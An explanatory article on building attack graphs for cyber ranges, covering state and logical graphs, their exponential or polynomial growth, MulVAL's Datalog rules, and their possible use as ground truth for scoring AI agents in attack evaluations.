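# Generating attack graphs for cyber ranges: state enumeration, logical graphs and their use as ground truth for AI agents

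## What is an attack graph, and how could it be used to score an AI agent?

An attack graph is a map of the steps by which an intruder could take control of a computer network, one machine after another. Researchers began proposing programs to draw these maps in the late 1990s, mainly to show administrators which weaknesses to repair first. Attack graphs could now also help score AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses commands and runs them by itself. Companies and government institutes let these agents attack test networks to find out what they can do. To report more than whether an agent got in, a tester needs a record of what was possible on the network. An attack graph could serve as that record, called the ground truth, if it is accurate.

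The test network is a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines that people build to attack and defend. Each machine on it is a host. Attackers can rarely reach the most valuable host directly, so they work towards it in steps. Ammann, Pamula and colleagues describe the usual break-in as a chain in which every step prepares for later ones, in *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* (2005).

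Along the way, the attacker gains privileges, which are things the attacker controls, such as the right to run code as a given user on a given host. An exploit is a single attack step. It has preconditions, which must hold before it can work, and postconditions, which hold once it has worked. Sheyner and Wing write out several exploits in full in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), including an attack on Microsoft's web server program IIS. Its preconditions are that the attacker has at least ordinary user rights on some source host, that the target runs the vulnerable program, that the source can reach the target on port 80 (the usual channel for web traffic), and that the attacker does not already have administrator rights on the target. Afterwards, the attacker has administrator rights on the target, and the web server program is no longer running. A route is a sequence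 of exploits that leads from the attacker's starting point to a goal.

*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a system that plans attacks for cyber defence exercises, represents the attacker's position as a set *s* of shells, which are command-line sessions on particular hosts, each with or without administrator rights. Each exploit requires a set *exec* of shells and a set *conn* of network connections, and yields a set *result* of shells if it succeeds. The attacker can try an exploit if *exec* ⊆ *s* and the connections in *conn* exist. Success changes *s* to *s* ∪ *result*, and failure leaves *s* unchanged.

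### An example network

Suppose a company has *n* front servers and one database server, and an attacker on the internet has the goal of compromising the database server. The attacker can exploit each front server directly from the internet, but the front servers cannot reach one another. The database server can be reached from every front server but not from the internet, and the attacker can exploit it from any front server they have compromised.

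For *n* = 2 this is essentially the network that Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, use as an illustration, with a web server and a file server in front. Write W, F and D for the privilege of running code on the web server, the file server and the database server. The attacker then has these exploits to choose from:

| Exploit | Preconditions | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
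| Internet to web server | The internet can reach the web service; the service is vulnerable | W |
| Internet to file server | The internet can reach the file service; the service is vulnerable | F |
| Web server to database server | W; the web server can reach the database server; the database server is vulnerable | D |
| File server to database server | F; the file server can reach the database server; the database server is vulnerable | D |

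One way to draw the network is as a state graph, in which each node describes the whole network and everything the attacker holds. In the first node, the attacker holds nothing inside the company. Arrows lead from it to W, where the attacker holds the web server, and to F, where they hold the file server. From W, the attacker can either take the file server from the internet, which leads to WF, or take the database server, which leads to WD. From F, arrows lead to WF and FD. From WF, WD or FD, one more exploit leads to WFD, where the attacker holds all three servers. Taking the web server and then the file server leads to the same node as taking them in the reverse order, because a node describes what the attacker holds, not how they got it.

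State graphs are the older construction. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler used nodes that combined machines, access levels and the effects of the attack so far, with an edge for each action that changes them. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a state graph as a tuple (*S*, →, *S*₀, *S*ₛ), where *S* is a set of states, → links each state to its possible successors, *S*₀ is the set of initial states, and *S*ₛ is the set of states in which the attacker has succeeded. In the example, *S*₀ contains only the starting node, and *S*ₛ contains WD, FD and WFD. Any path from *S*₀ to *S*ₛ is a route.

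The other kind of attack graph is a dependency graph, or logical graph. Each privilege and each piece of configuration, such as "the internet can reach the web service", appears once, as a fact. No node represents a combination of privileges, such as "web server and file server both taken". The facts are connected by derivations, each of which applies a general attack rule to particular facts and gives one way to obtain a privilege.

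The graph can be read backwards from the goal, D, which has two derivations below it. Either is enough. One requires all of the following: the connection from the web server to the database server, the database server's vulnerability, and W. The other requires the connection from the file server, the same vulnerability, and F. W and F each have a single derivation, which depends only on configuration. The graph therefore alternates between "or" at the privileges and "and" at the derivations. A route can be recovered by choosing one derivation for D, then one for the privilege it depends on, and carrying out the steps in reverse order.

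Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) write in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* that a state graph illustrates "how the attack can happen" and a logical graph illustrates "why the attack can happen". For two front servers, the choice hardly matters because both graphs show the same routes.

### What a scorer asks of the graph

Suppose an agent attacks the example network. The agent tries to exploit the database server directly from the internet and fails, according to its log. It then exploits the file server, then the web server, and from the web server it exploits the database server.

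The graph shows whether each step the agent tried was possible. The first attempt was not, because no connection leads from the internet to the database server. The graph distinguishes this mistake from failing to carry out an exploit whose preconditions all hold, while a bare record of failures would not.

The attainable privileges were W, F and D, and this agent obtained all three. Knowing which privileges were attainable matters more when an agent gets stuck. If this agent had stopped after taking the file server, the graph would show that it could still have reached D from there, so the agent would have caused the failure, not a dead end in the range.

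The graph also shows routes the agent did not take. It could have reached the goal through the file server alone or the web server alone, using two exploits either way. It used three, so one did not contribute to the goal. Whether that should lower its score depends on the test. In a larger example by Sheyner and Wing, the shortest route takes four steps and sets off the network's intrusion alarm, while another takes an extra step through a Windows machine and avoids the alarm. A scorer who knew only the length of the shortest route would penalise an attacker for taking the stealthier one.

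Scoring people against a graph has a precedent on cyber ranges. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) describes a program that builds a reference graph from the attacking team's report, builds another graph from the defending team's report, and compares the two to produce a score. This reference graph covers only the attack that took place, but scoring an attacker also requires a graph of the other attacks that were possible.

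Some evaluations of AI agents measure partial progress as well as final success, by counting how many steps an agent completes from a list that people wrote beforehand. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how many steps of a fixed 32-step attack each model completed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Scoring against a generated graph might work better because agents could get credit for working routes that nobody thought to write down. It would also avoid drawing the graph by hand, which Konsta and colleagues note is tedious and error-prone for attack models in general.

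### Complete, sound and computable

The answers are useful only if the graph is complete, sound and computable. A complete graph contains every route that works on the real network, and a sound graph contains only routes that work there. A graph is computable if a program can build it and use it to answer the scorer's questions with the time and memory the tester has.

It is easy to make an attack graph either complete or sound, but hard to make it both. A graph that includes every conceivable exploit between every pair of hosts is complete but useless, and an empty graph is sound.

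A route missing from the graph can make scores misleading. Suppose the range's builders overlook the weakness in the file server, so their graph contains only the route through the web server (W, then D). An agent that goes through the file server and takes the database gains D, one of the two privileges in the graph, and scores 50%. A second agent that takes the web server and gets no further gains only W, but also scores 50%, even though it never reached the goal. The first agent's opening exploit also counts as an impossible step, although it worked.

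Errors in the graph also distort measures of efficiency. Suppose the builders left the database server open to the internet by mistake, so that one exploit is enough to take it, but the shortest route in the graph still has two. An agent that uses two exploits then appears optimal, and an agent that finds the opening appears to beat the optimum.

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran six AI systems on web applications and multi-host ranges. The systems found valid vulnerabilities that were not in the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program, that let an attacker write arbitrary files. A graph generator that starts from known vulnerabilities avoids the oversights of whoever writes the list, but it would also have missed the ComfyUI vulnerability, because it can't include flaws that nobody knows about.

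Older claims that attack graphs are complete need careful reading, because a graph can contain everything in its model of the network and still be too incomplete for scoring an agent. Sheyner and Wing state that their method guarantees "exhaustive" graphs, with no attack missed, but the guarantee applies only to their model. They warn that an administrator who fills the model from an external vulnerability scanner alone can miss important attacks. They also disable any exploit whose main purpose the attacker has already achieved by other means. This keeps the graph small but, as they concede, rules out using an exploit for its side effects.

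The graph can also make the opposite error and list an exploit that doesn't work. Suppose it includes the file server exploit because the installed version number matches a known vulnerability, but the exploit fails on this machine. An agent that takes the web server and then the database server has done everything possible, yet it holds only two of the three listed privileges. If there are *n* front servers and the exploit fails on *k* < *n* of them, a flawless agent gains *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* + 1 privileges in the graph. With ten front servers and four failures, that is 7 out of 11, or 64%, and a reader of the score would conclude that the agent had left a third of the network untouched. If the exploit fails on every front server, the test is impossible to pass and all agents fail it.

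Version numbers are an unreliable guide to which exploits will work. Tung and colleagues tested Cochise, an open-source attack agent, on a network of 46 hosts. It identified a catalogued vulnerability and several suspect WordPress plugins, none of which were exploitable on that target. It also dismissed a potentially working exploit, without testing it, because the version did not match. A graph built from version data alone can therefore include exploits that fail and omit exploits that work.

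A tester who relies on agents' logs to correct the graph will tend to find missing routes sooner than false ones. If an agent succeeds at a step that the graph lacks, the log records it, and one success proves that the step works, though the tester will find only the missing routes that some agent happened to take. If the graph lists an exploit that never works, the logs contain only failed attempts, which look the same as failures caused by an agent's lack of skill.

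Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, generated graphs for 54 web-hacking tasks. They fed the output of three scanners into MulVAL, an open-source tool that derives logical graphs from facts about a network and general attack rules. Every task yielded a graph with a path to the goal, but on average the graphs covered only 53.7% of the kinds of vulnerability that the task depended on, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to them. Just over half of the tasks had full coverage. In the rest, the graph showed a path to the goal but left out at least one kind of vulnerability that the task depended on.

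These figures only approximate completeness and soundness, because an irrelevant path may still work and a graph can include the right kind of vulnerability in a route that fails. They also reflect new rules, which Stevanovic and Wachter wrote with the help of a language model, as much as MulVAL itself. Even so, a scorer would need to do a good deal of checking before using graphs like these as ground truth.

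Computability directly affects the other demands. If a builder runs out of memory and cuts the graph off halfway, the graph is no longer complete. This is not a risk with two front servers, but a state graph needs room for every combination of servers that the attacker might hold, and as *n* grows, the number of combinations grows much faster than the network.

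## Why do graphs of network states grow exponentially, and can computing power keep up?

Each additional exploit that works regardless of the others doubles the number of combinations of privileges the attacker might hold, so a state graph grows exponentially with the number of such exploits. A computer with twice the speed and memory can handle roughly one more of them.

Phillips and Swiler warned in 1998 that generating a node for every subset of machines would be "impossible even for small systems". They had not yet generated a graph of realistic size. Most later work on state graphs has tried to delay the point at which the computer runs out of time or memory.

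### Searching forward from the start

Phillips and Swiler's method uses attack templates, which describe generic attack steps and what each one requires. A program matches the templates against a configuration file, which lists the machines and their connections, and against a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. One template for exploiting a vulnerable web service can therefore yield many exploits, one for each combination of a host that runs the service and a place from which the attacker can reach it.

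In their 1998 example, they work backwards from the attacker's goal and mention forward search as an alternative. Their later prototype searches forward, as they explain in a patent filed in 2001, *Method and tool for network vulnerability analysis*. The program puts the attacker's starting state in a queue. It then takes a state out of the queue, applies every template whose requirements hold there, and works out the resulting states. If a resulting state is new, the program creates a node for it and adds the state to the queue. If the graph already contains the state, the program only draws an edge (an arrow) to the existing node. Goal states get a node but do not join the queue. The search ends when the queue is empty.

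In the example network with two front servers, the program creates WF while processing W. When it processes F, it finds that WF already exists and draws a second edge to it.

The prototype stores only what has changed in each state since the start of the attack, which makes the nodes smaller but does not reduce their number.

### Letting a model checker find every route

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues used a model checker for the search, a program that engineers use to find design errors in circuits and protocols. They published the method in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), and Longstaff and Wing reprinted the paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004).

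A model checker takes a model of a system and a property that should always hold. If the property can fail, it normally returns one counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. When the system is a network and the property is that the attacker never controls the database server, a counterexample is a route the attacker can take to control that server. One route is enough to prove that the network is insecure, but an attack graph combines all such routes. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues therefore modified a model checker called NuSMV to return every counterexample.

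Their model describes the network with state variables. Some record which ports each host can reach on the others, which services and vulnerabilities each host has, and which hosts accept logins from another host without a password. Each host also has a variable for the attacker's privilege level there, which is none, user or root (full control). Another variable records whether the intrusion alarm has gone off. A state is one assignment of values to all the variables.

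The model also has variables for the exploit the attacker will try next, its source and its target. The model checker tries all the exploits because it must consider every permitted choice. But one situation on the network can then appear as several states, one for each exploit the attacker might try next.

A pair of states (*s*, *s*′) belongs to the transition relation *R* if some exploit's preconditions hold in *s* and its postconditions hold in *s*′. The safety property has the form AG(¬unsafe), which means that no state on any path is unsafe. In the 2002 experiments, a state was unsafe if the attacker had root privileges on the database host and had not set off the alarm.

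The algorithm then builds the graph as follows:

1. Compute the set of states that are reachable from the initial state.
2. Within that set, find the unsafe states. Add every state from which one step leads into the collection, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
3. Keep the transitions in *R* that start and end inside the collection.

The graph consists of the states from step 2 and the transitions from step 3. Any path from the initial state to an unsafe state is a counterexample, and the graph contains every counterexample the model allows. Counterexamples that pass through the same state share its node, so the program does not have to list them separately.

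Step 2 discards states from which the attacker can no longer succeed. Phillips and Swiler's forward search explores these states, and Sheyner, Haines and colleagues expected significant savings from avoiding them. In the larger of their two experiments, however, step 2 removed only 4% of the reachable states, leaving 5,948 of 6,190.

The smaller experiment had two target hosts, the attacker's own machine and four types of exploit. Its state variables took up 91 bits, which allows 2⁹¹ (about 2.5 × 10²⁷) combinations of values, but only 101 states were reachable, and the program finished in about 5 seconds. The larger experiment added two hosts, four types of exploit, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings. Its state variables took up 229 bits, the finished graph had 68,364 edges, and the program took two hours.

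### Symbolic and explicit-state search

NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, represents a whole set of states by a logical formula instead of listing them one by one. It stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, a compact notation for functions of yes/no variables. This can save an enormous amount of space. For example, if *k* yes/no variables can take any values, the formula "true" represents all 2ᵏ states. But the diagrams can become huge, depending on how the variables interact and on the order in which the program considers them.

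Sheyner's doctoral thesis, *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs* (2004), reports that the symbolic algorithm at first failed on an attack graph model with only six hundred reachable states, because the diagrams grew too large. With a better ordering of the variables, it finished but took over two hours. This may be the same two-hour run that the 2002 paper describes, although the accounts don't quite match. The paper gives ten times as many reachable states, and it attributes only five minutes to the model checking and most of the rest to writing out the graph.

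Sheyner then switched to an explicit-state algorithm, which visits the reachable states one at a time. It follows one path as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next. It records the states it has visited in a hash table, where finding a state takes about the same time however many are stored. The algorithm does a roughly fixed amount of work for each transition it follows, so its running time is linear in the number of reachable transitions.

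In Sheyner's 108 test cases, running time rose almost linearly with the number of edges. The largest graph took 38 seconds and had 46,000 states and 838,000 edges, about twelve times as many edges as in the two-hour symbolic run. Sheyner reports an average of 0.112 seconds per 1,000 edges, but the largest graph took only 0.045 seconds per 1,000, so it is safer to treat these figures as a range.

*Scenario Graphs Applied to Security* (Wing, 2003) explains why the symbolic algorithm performed worse than explicit-state search. The models had few reachable states, which favors explicit-state search, but many variables, which hinder symbolic search. The symbolic program could spend hours building its diagrams even when the attacker could reach very little. The paper cautions that the comparison is not definitive, since the team had not tuned the symbolic version.

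Explicit-state search takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially, so the search does not solve the problem.

### How fast the graph grows

Suppose an attacker can carry out *k* exploits in any order, and none of them affects the others. A state records whether each exploit has succeeded, so there are 2ᵏ states.

In a state where *j* exploits have succeeded, *k* − *j* remain, and each gives an edge to another state. On average across all the states, half of the exploits remain, so the graph has 2ᵏ × *k*/2, or *k* · 2ᵏ⁻¹, edges. The attacker can carry out all *k* exploits in *k*! different orders, and each order is a separate path through the graph. The work of listing the paths one by one would therefore grow even faster than the work of building a state graph.

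In the example network, the attacker can hold any combination of the *n* front servers, which gives 2ⁿ states without the database server. The attacker can add the database server to every combination except the empty one, because reaching it requires a front server. That gives another 2ⁿ − 1 states, for a total of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. With two front servers there are 7 states, and with twenty there are 2,097,151.

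A state graph grows exponentially when the attacker has many choices that remain open whatever else they do. For example, if twenty front servers all face the internet, the attacker has twenty such choices. The number of hosts alone doesn't determine the graph's size. If a thousand hosts stand in a line, and the attacker can reach each one only from the host before it, the graph has just 1,001 states.

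Ou and colleagues ran Sheyner's tool on networks in which every host could reach every other and each host had five vulnerabilities. The running time grew exponentially as they added hosts. With 10 hosts, the tool took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. That time agrees reasonably well with the 8 to 19 minutes expected from Sheyner's figures for a graph of that size, although the two teams used different computers.

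The number of edges is surprisingly large for 10 hosts. If a state recorded only which hosts the attacker held, there would be 1,024 states. Each could have at most about 500 exploits leading out of it (ten sources, ten targets and five vulnerabilities), so the graph would have at most about half a million edges. The tool's states must therefore have recorded something more. Variables for the next exploit, like those in the 2002 model, would be enough to explain the difference. The choice of state variables can evidently make the graph of the same network many times larger.

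The following table shows the growth for independent exploits. The last column assumes the speed that Ou and colleagues measured.

| Independent exploits (*k*) | States (2ᵏ) | Edges (*k* · 2ᵏ⁻¹) | Orders (*k*!) | Time at 10 million edges per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 3,628,800 | Half a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10³² | 17 days |
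| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 63 years |

Computers have become much faster since 2006, but even one a thousand times faster would need 23 days to finish the graph for 40 exploits and 80 years for 50.

Memory is just as much of an obstacle, because the program must remember every state it has visited. Sheyner tried two ways of using less. One stores only an 8-byte hash of each state. Two states can have the same hash, and if the program confuses them, it may skip part of the graph and draw edges for steps that don't exist, so the result might be neither complete nor sound. The other method uses 14 bytes per state and avoids these errors by reconstructing earlier states when it needs them, which takes longer. Even at 14 bytes each, the states for 40 independent exploits would fill 15 terabytes, not counting the edges.

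Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that no system they reviewed had analysed a network of more than 20 hosts. They wanted attack graphs for company networks with 10,000 to 100,000 hosts.

### A computing cluster and 150 computers

Two decades later, Li and Hale tried to solve the problem with a computing cluster, a group of computers that share a task. Their test network has 150 computers arranged as a tree. The attacker can reach the servers from the internet, and each compromised server gives access to the workstations connected to it. Only 20% of the computers have a vulnerability the attacker can exploit. Even so, its state graph has 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges, and takes up 13.5 gigabytes.

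These totals make it possible to work out what the vulnerable part of the network probably looks like. Consider a branch with one exploitable server and two exploitable workstations behind it. Either the attacker holds nothing there, or they hold the server along with any of the four combinations of workstations. That makes 1 + 4 = 5 states. A branch with one server and one workstation has 1 + 2 = 3 states. The branches don't affect one another, so the numbers of states multiply. Nine branches of five states and one of three give

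(1 + 4)⁹ × (1 + 2) = 5,859,375 states.

The number of edges fits as well. A branch with five states has five edges, and a branch with three states has two. Each edge appears once for every combination of states in the other branches, so the total is

9 × 5 × (5⁸ × 3) + 2 × 5⁹ = 145 × 5⁸ = 56,640,625 edges.

This layout is a reconstruction from the totals. It has 29 exploitable hosts (nine branches of three and one of two), one fewer than the 30 that make up 20% of 150. Perhaps the thirtieth vulnerable computer is a workstation behind a server that the attacker can't compromise. The attacker could then never reach it, so it would add nothing to either total.

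Li and Hale's program works in three phases. First, every machine in the cluster expands the same early states until there are enough states to divide among the machines. Then each machine explores the graph from its own share, using many threads (parallel streams of work). Finally, the master machine collects and merges the partial graphs.

With two machines running 40 threads each, the whole run took 136.62 seconds, including 0.48 for preparation, 65.65 for exploration and 69.47 for merging. Merging, the longest phase, consisted mostly of combining the edges (42.29 seconds) and sending the partial graph from one machine to the other (23.95 seconds).

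Each time Li and Hale doubled the number of threads per machine, the exploration phase took about half as long. Adding machines, however, made the run slower. When they went from two machines to three and then four, with eight threads each, the first two phases took about as long as before, but merging took longer because every additional machine had to send its partial graph to the master.

Even the exploration phase did not get faster with four machines, probably because the machines explore independently and do not share which states they have found. In the example network, if one machine starts from W and another from F, both will discover WF, WFD and everything that follows from them. The machines therefore repeat much of each other's work, and the master has to discard the duplicates.

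Li and Hale note that spreading the work over several machines still helps with memory limits. A typical machine in their cluster had about 30 gigabytes of memory, and the master needed room for two partial graphs at once. They suggest merging the partial graphs in pairs, or leaving them unmerged in a distributed database. If a master merges them, though, the finished graph has to fit on that one machine.

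This result shows that a state graph for 150 computers is feasible if few of them are vulnerable and the attacker's options are limited. Graphs for larger networks of the same kind are unlikely to be feasible. Adding a second, identical set of branches would square the number of states, because each state of the first half could occur with each state of the second. The graph would then have about 3.4 × 10¹³ states and need some 80 petabytes at the same storage per state.

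### Partial-order reduction

Because enumerating every state quickly becomes infeasible, researchers have looked for parts of the graph they can leave out, such as the different orders of independent exploits. If an attacker can compromise the web server and the file server in either order with the same result, the graph can show just one order. Model checkers use this idea, which is called partial-order reduction.

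Swiler and Phillips's prototype already had a version of it. The program ranks the vulnerabilities, and the attacker must acquire those with a lower rank first. To find the ranks, it draws an edge from one vulnerability to another wherever the first can help the attacker acquire the second, and sorts the vulnerabilities so that causes come before effects. Vulnerabilities that can lead to each other share a rank, and the program generates both orders for them.

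For *k* independent exploits, this leaves one path to each state instead of up to *k*! paths. The number of edges falls from *k* · 2ᵏ⁻¹ to 2ᵏ − 1, because every state except the first keeps only one incoming edge. With 20 exploits, it falls from about 10.5 million to about 1 million. But there are still 2ᵏ states, since the attacker can exploit any combination of vulnerabilities in the approved order. This is consistent with Lippmann and Ingols's statement that the prototype's graphs could still grow combinatorially.

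A program can save much more if it only has to check whether the attacker can reach the goal. It can then follow the independent exploits in one fixed order, which leaves a chain of *k* + 1 states. But an agent might use a different order, and a successful step could then lead to a state that isn't in the graph. The scorer would need a list of which exploits can be used in any order to avoid marking that step as an error.

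Partial-order reduction also doesn't remove routes that use different exploits. Suppose an attacker must pass through *m* layers of a network, each with two servers, and needs to compromise only one server per layer. There are 2ᵐ ways to choose the servers. Each choice uses a different set of exploits and leaves the attacker in control of different servers, so none is a reordering of another. Ou and colleagues say more generally that state graphs can remain exponential after partial-order reduction, and add that nobody had shown that the technique makes attack graphs much more scalable.

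### Grouping identical hosts

Symmetry reduces the number of states in a different way. If the *n* front servers in the example network are identical, a state only needs to record how many of them the attacker holds. The attacker can hold from 0 to *n* of them, and can also hold the database server if they hold at least one front server. The graph then has (*n* + 1) + *n* = 2*n* + 1 states. With twenty front servers, that means 41 states instead of 2,097,151.

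The state graph for Li and Hale's network would shrink almost as much. If the nine larger branches in the reconstruction are identical, and so are the two workstations within each branch, only 660 of the 5,859,375 states are distinct. For those nine branches, the program would need to record only how many are untouched, how many have lost just the server, how many have lost the server and one workstation, and how many have lost the server and both workstations.

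Phillips and Swiler suggested in 1998 that the program should build the graph for identical machines only once. But Lippmann and Ingols note that it is incorrect to group hosts with the same configuration and vulnerabilities if they differ in which other hosts they can reach or which can reach them. A single firewall rule that applies to only one server is enough to prevent grouping it with otherwise identical servers.

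With several groups of identical hosts, the program needs one count for each group, and the numbers of possible counts multiply. A group of two hosts has three possible counts (0, 1 or 2), so ten such pairs of independently exploitable hosts give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, compared with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 if the program tracks each host separately. Grouping saves nothing when no two hosts are alike, as in the original example, where the web server and file server have different vulnerabilities. Tracking those two separately is useful for scoring anyway, because an agent may be able to exploit one and not the other.

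### More processors and smaller targets

Parallel search divides the work among processors but doesn't reduce it. At best, *p* processors are *p* times as fast as one, which allows about log₂ *p* more independent exploits in the same time. *Concurrency Strategies for Attack Graph Generation* (Li, Hawrylak and Hale, 2019) reports a tenfold speed-up over a serial program, enough for about three more exploits. Another design that Li and Hale review divides the network among several search agents with a shared memory. It ran 2.65 times as fast on a four-core computer, enough for one more exploit.

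Cook, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Attack Graph Generation*, planned a generator for a computer cluster because exhaustive search was often impractical on a single computer. Li, Hawrylak and Hale (2020), in *Implementing an Attack Graph Generator in CUDA*, moved the work to graphics processors, which can carry out thousands of simple operations at once. According to Li and Hale, programs of this kind slow down sharply when the graph outgrows the available memory. If anything, faster processing makes this happen earlier because the program fills the memory sooner.

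A program can also remove everything irrelevant to a single target. The generator in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) does this before it lists the paths to the target. Pruning shrinks the search, but the number of remaining paths can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Pruning would not help in the example network, because every front server is on a route to the database server.

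Cao, Lv and Hu, in *An attack graph generation method based on parallel computing*, split the network into parts, generate a graph for each part in parallel, and then merge the results into one graph. Where the parts are independent, it might be better to keep their graphs separate. In the reconstruction of Li and Hale's network, the ten branches drawn separately have only 48 states in total (five in each of nine branches and three in the other). Those 48 states contain all the information in the full graph of 5,859,375 states, because nothing the attacker does in one branch affects another. Few networks divide into independent parts like this. Logical graphs such as MulVAL's can avoid listing the combinations even when the parts are connected, but only by assuming that no exploit takes away something the attacker needs later.

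## How do logical attack graphs stay polynomial?

A logical graph avoids exponential growth by having one node for each fact instead of one for each combination of facts. Its size is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of hosts *N*, such as *N*² or *N*³.

The saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that no attack step removes a privilege or condition that another step needs. For example, an attacker who takes the web server can still do everything they could before. So once a program has found a way to take the web server, it never has to consider what happens if the attacker leaves that server alone.

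### Marking conditions instead of listing states

*Scalable, graph-based network vulnerability analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) used this assumption to replace the search through states with a graph of dependencies. The graph has a node for every exploit and every condition. Arrows run from each exploit's preconditions to the exploit, and from the exploit to its postconditions.

Ou (2005), in *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis*, describes the search as a marking process. The program first marks the conditions that hold before the attack. When all of an exploit's preconditions are marked, the program marks the exploit and its postconditions. Marks are permanent, and the program stops when it can add no more.

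In the example network with two front servers, the program starts by marking the connections and vulnerabilities. It then marks both exploits from the internet, along with W and F. Because W is marked, the program can mark the exploit from the web server to the database server, and then D. D is already marked when the program reaches the exploit from the file server, but it marks that exploit too because it is another way to obtain D. The search ends after four exploits, and the program never considers a combination such as WF.

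Ammann and colleagues gave an upper bound of O(|*A*|² · |*E*|) for the running time, where |*A*| is the number of conditions, which they call attributes, and |*E*| is the number of exploits. A simple program that repeatedly loops through all the exploits would stay within this bound. If the program searches the whole list of attributes to check each exploit's preconditions, a pass takes on the order of |*A*| · |*E*| operations. Every pass except the last marks at least one new attribute, so the program needs at most |*A*| + 1 passes.

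Ou and colleagues expressed the bound in terms of the number of hosts, *N*. An exploit typically involves a source and a target, so *N* hosts allow about *N*² exploits. The attributes should include which hosts can reach which others, so there are about *N*² attributes too. The bound becomes (*N*²)² · *N*² = *N*⁶, or 10¹⁸ operations for 1,000 hosts.

They call this a very conservative estimate, and they found no measurements of the algorithm on large networks. A program would be far faster than the bound suggests if it counted the unmarked preconditions of each exploit and lowered the count whenever it marked one. It would follow each arrow only once, and there are only about *N*² arrows if every exploit has a limited number of conditions.

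### Facts and rules in MulVAL

Ou and colleagues consider the dependency graph equivalent to their own logical graph, but they produce theirs differently. MulVAL (Multihost, Multistage Vulnerability Analysis Language) describes attack steps as logical rules and uses an existing logic engine for the search. They expect this approach to be clearer and more trustworthy than a custom search program.

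The rules are written in Datalog, a subset of the programming language Prolog. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), which applies MulVAL to attacks on software suppliers, explains that a rule of the form *P*₀ :- *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ means *P*₀ is true when *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are all true.

MulVAL distinguishes two kinds of facts. Primitive facts describe the configuration and come from scanners and firewall settings. Derived facts describe what the attacker can do, and MulVAL obtains them by applying the rules. With shortened variable names, the rule for exploiting a service over the network is:

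```
execCode(A, H, U) :-
    networkService(H, Prog, Prot, Port, U),
    vulExists(H, V, Prog, remoteExploit, privEscalation),
    netAccess(A, H, Prot, Port).
```

Names that start with a capital letter are variables. Attacker A can run code on host H as user U if H runs a program as U that listens on some port, the program has a vulnerability V that gives remote attackers extra privileges, and A can reach that port. The first two conditions are primitive facts. The third is a derived fact, which can come from the rule for multi-hop access:

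```
netAccess(A, H2, Prot, Port) :-
    execCode(A, H1, AnyUser),
    hacl(H1, H2, Prot, Port).
```

Here hacl (short for "host access control list") records the connections the network allows from one host to another. If the attacker can run code on H1, and H1 can connect to a port on H2, the attacker can reach that port.

Suppose the web server in the example network runs a vulnerable program, httpd, as the user apache on port 80. The attacker is on the internet, which can connect to this port, so a separate rule for direct access yields netAccess(attacker, webServer, tcp, 80). The remote-exploit rule then yields execCode(attacker, webServer, apache), which is W. The multi-hop rule combines W with the connection between the two servers to derive that the attacker can reach the database service. Applying the remote-exploit rule again yields D.

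Rules can also describe ordinary features of an operating system. In an example by Ou and colleagues, an attacker breaks into a web server and wants to change files on a file server. The attacker can either exploit a vulnerability on the file server or use its sharing protocol, which trusts the web server and lets it write to a shared folder. The attacker plants a malicious program there and waits for someone on a workstation to run it.

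Datalog itself prevents exponential growth. A fact consists of a predicate, such as execCode, and a fixed number of names. With *c* names in the input and *p* predicates of at most *a* arguments each, there are at most *p* · *c*ᵃ possible facts. Rules can't create a new name for a combination such as "web server and file server both taken", so they can't produce one fact for each subset of hosts.

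### From the rules to a graph

MulVAL evaluates its rules with XSB, a Prolog system from Stony Brook University. Standard Prolog works backwards from a query. To find out whether the attacker can run code on the database server, it checks whether they can reach the server, then whether they control a host that can connect to it, and so on. It may repeat the same check many times, and if two hosts can attack each other, it can loop forever.

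XSB avoids both problems by tabling, which means storing each question in a table with the answers found so far and reusing those answers if the question comes up again. It stops when it finds no new answers to any question, and by then it has tried every derivation relevant to the original question.

Ou and colleagues added one extra condition to the end of each rule. It always succeeds, and its only purpose is to write a record to a file. XSB reaches it only when all the real conditions hold, so the file contains one record for each successful derivation, with the name of the rule, the fact it yielded and the facts it used. This file is the trace. To turn it into a graph, a second program does the following for each record:

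1. Create a derivation node and label it with the name of the rule.
2. Look up the node for the fact that the rule yielded, or create it if there is none. Draw an edge from this fact to the derivation node.
3. Look up or create a node for each fact that the rule used, and draw an edge from the derivation node to each of them.

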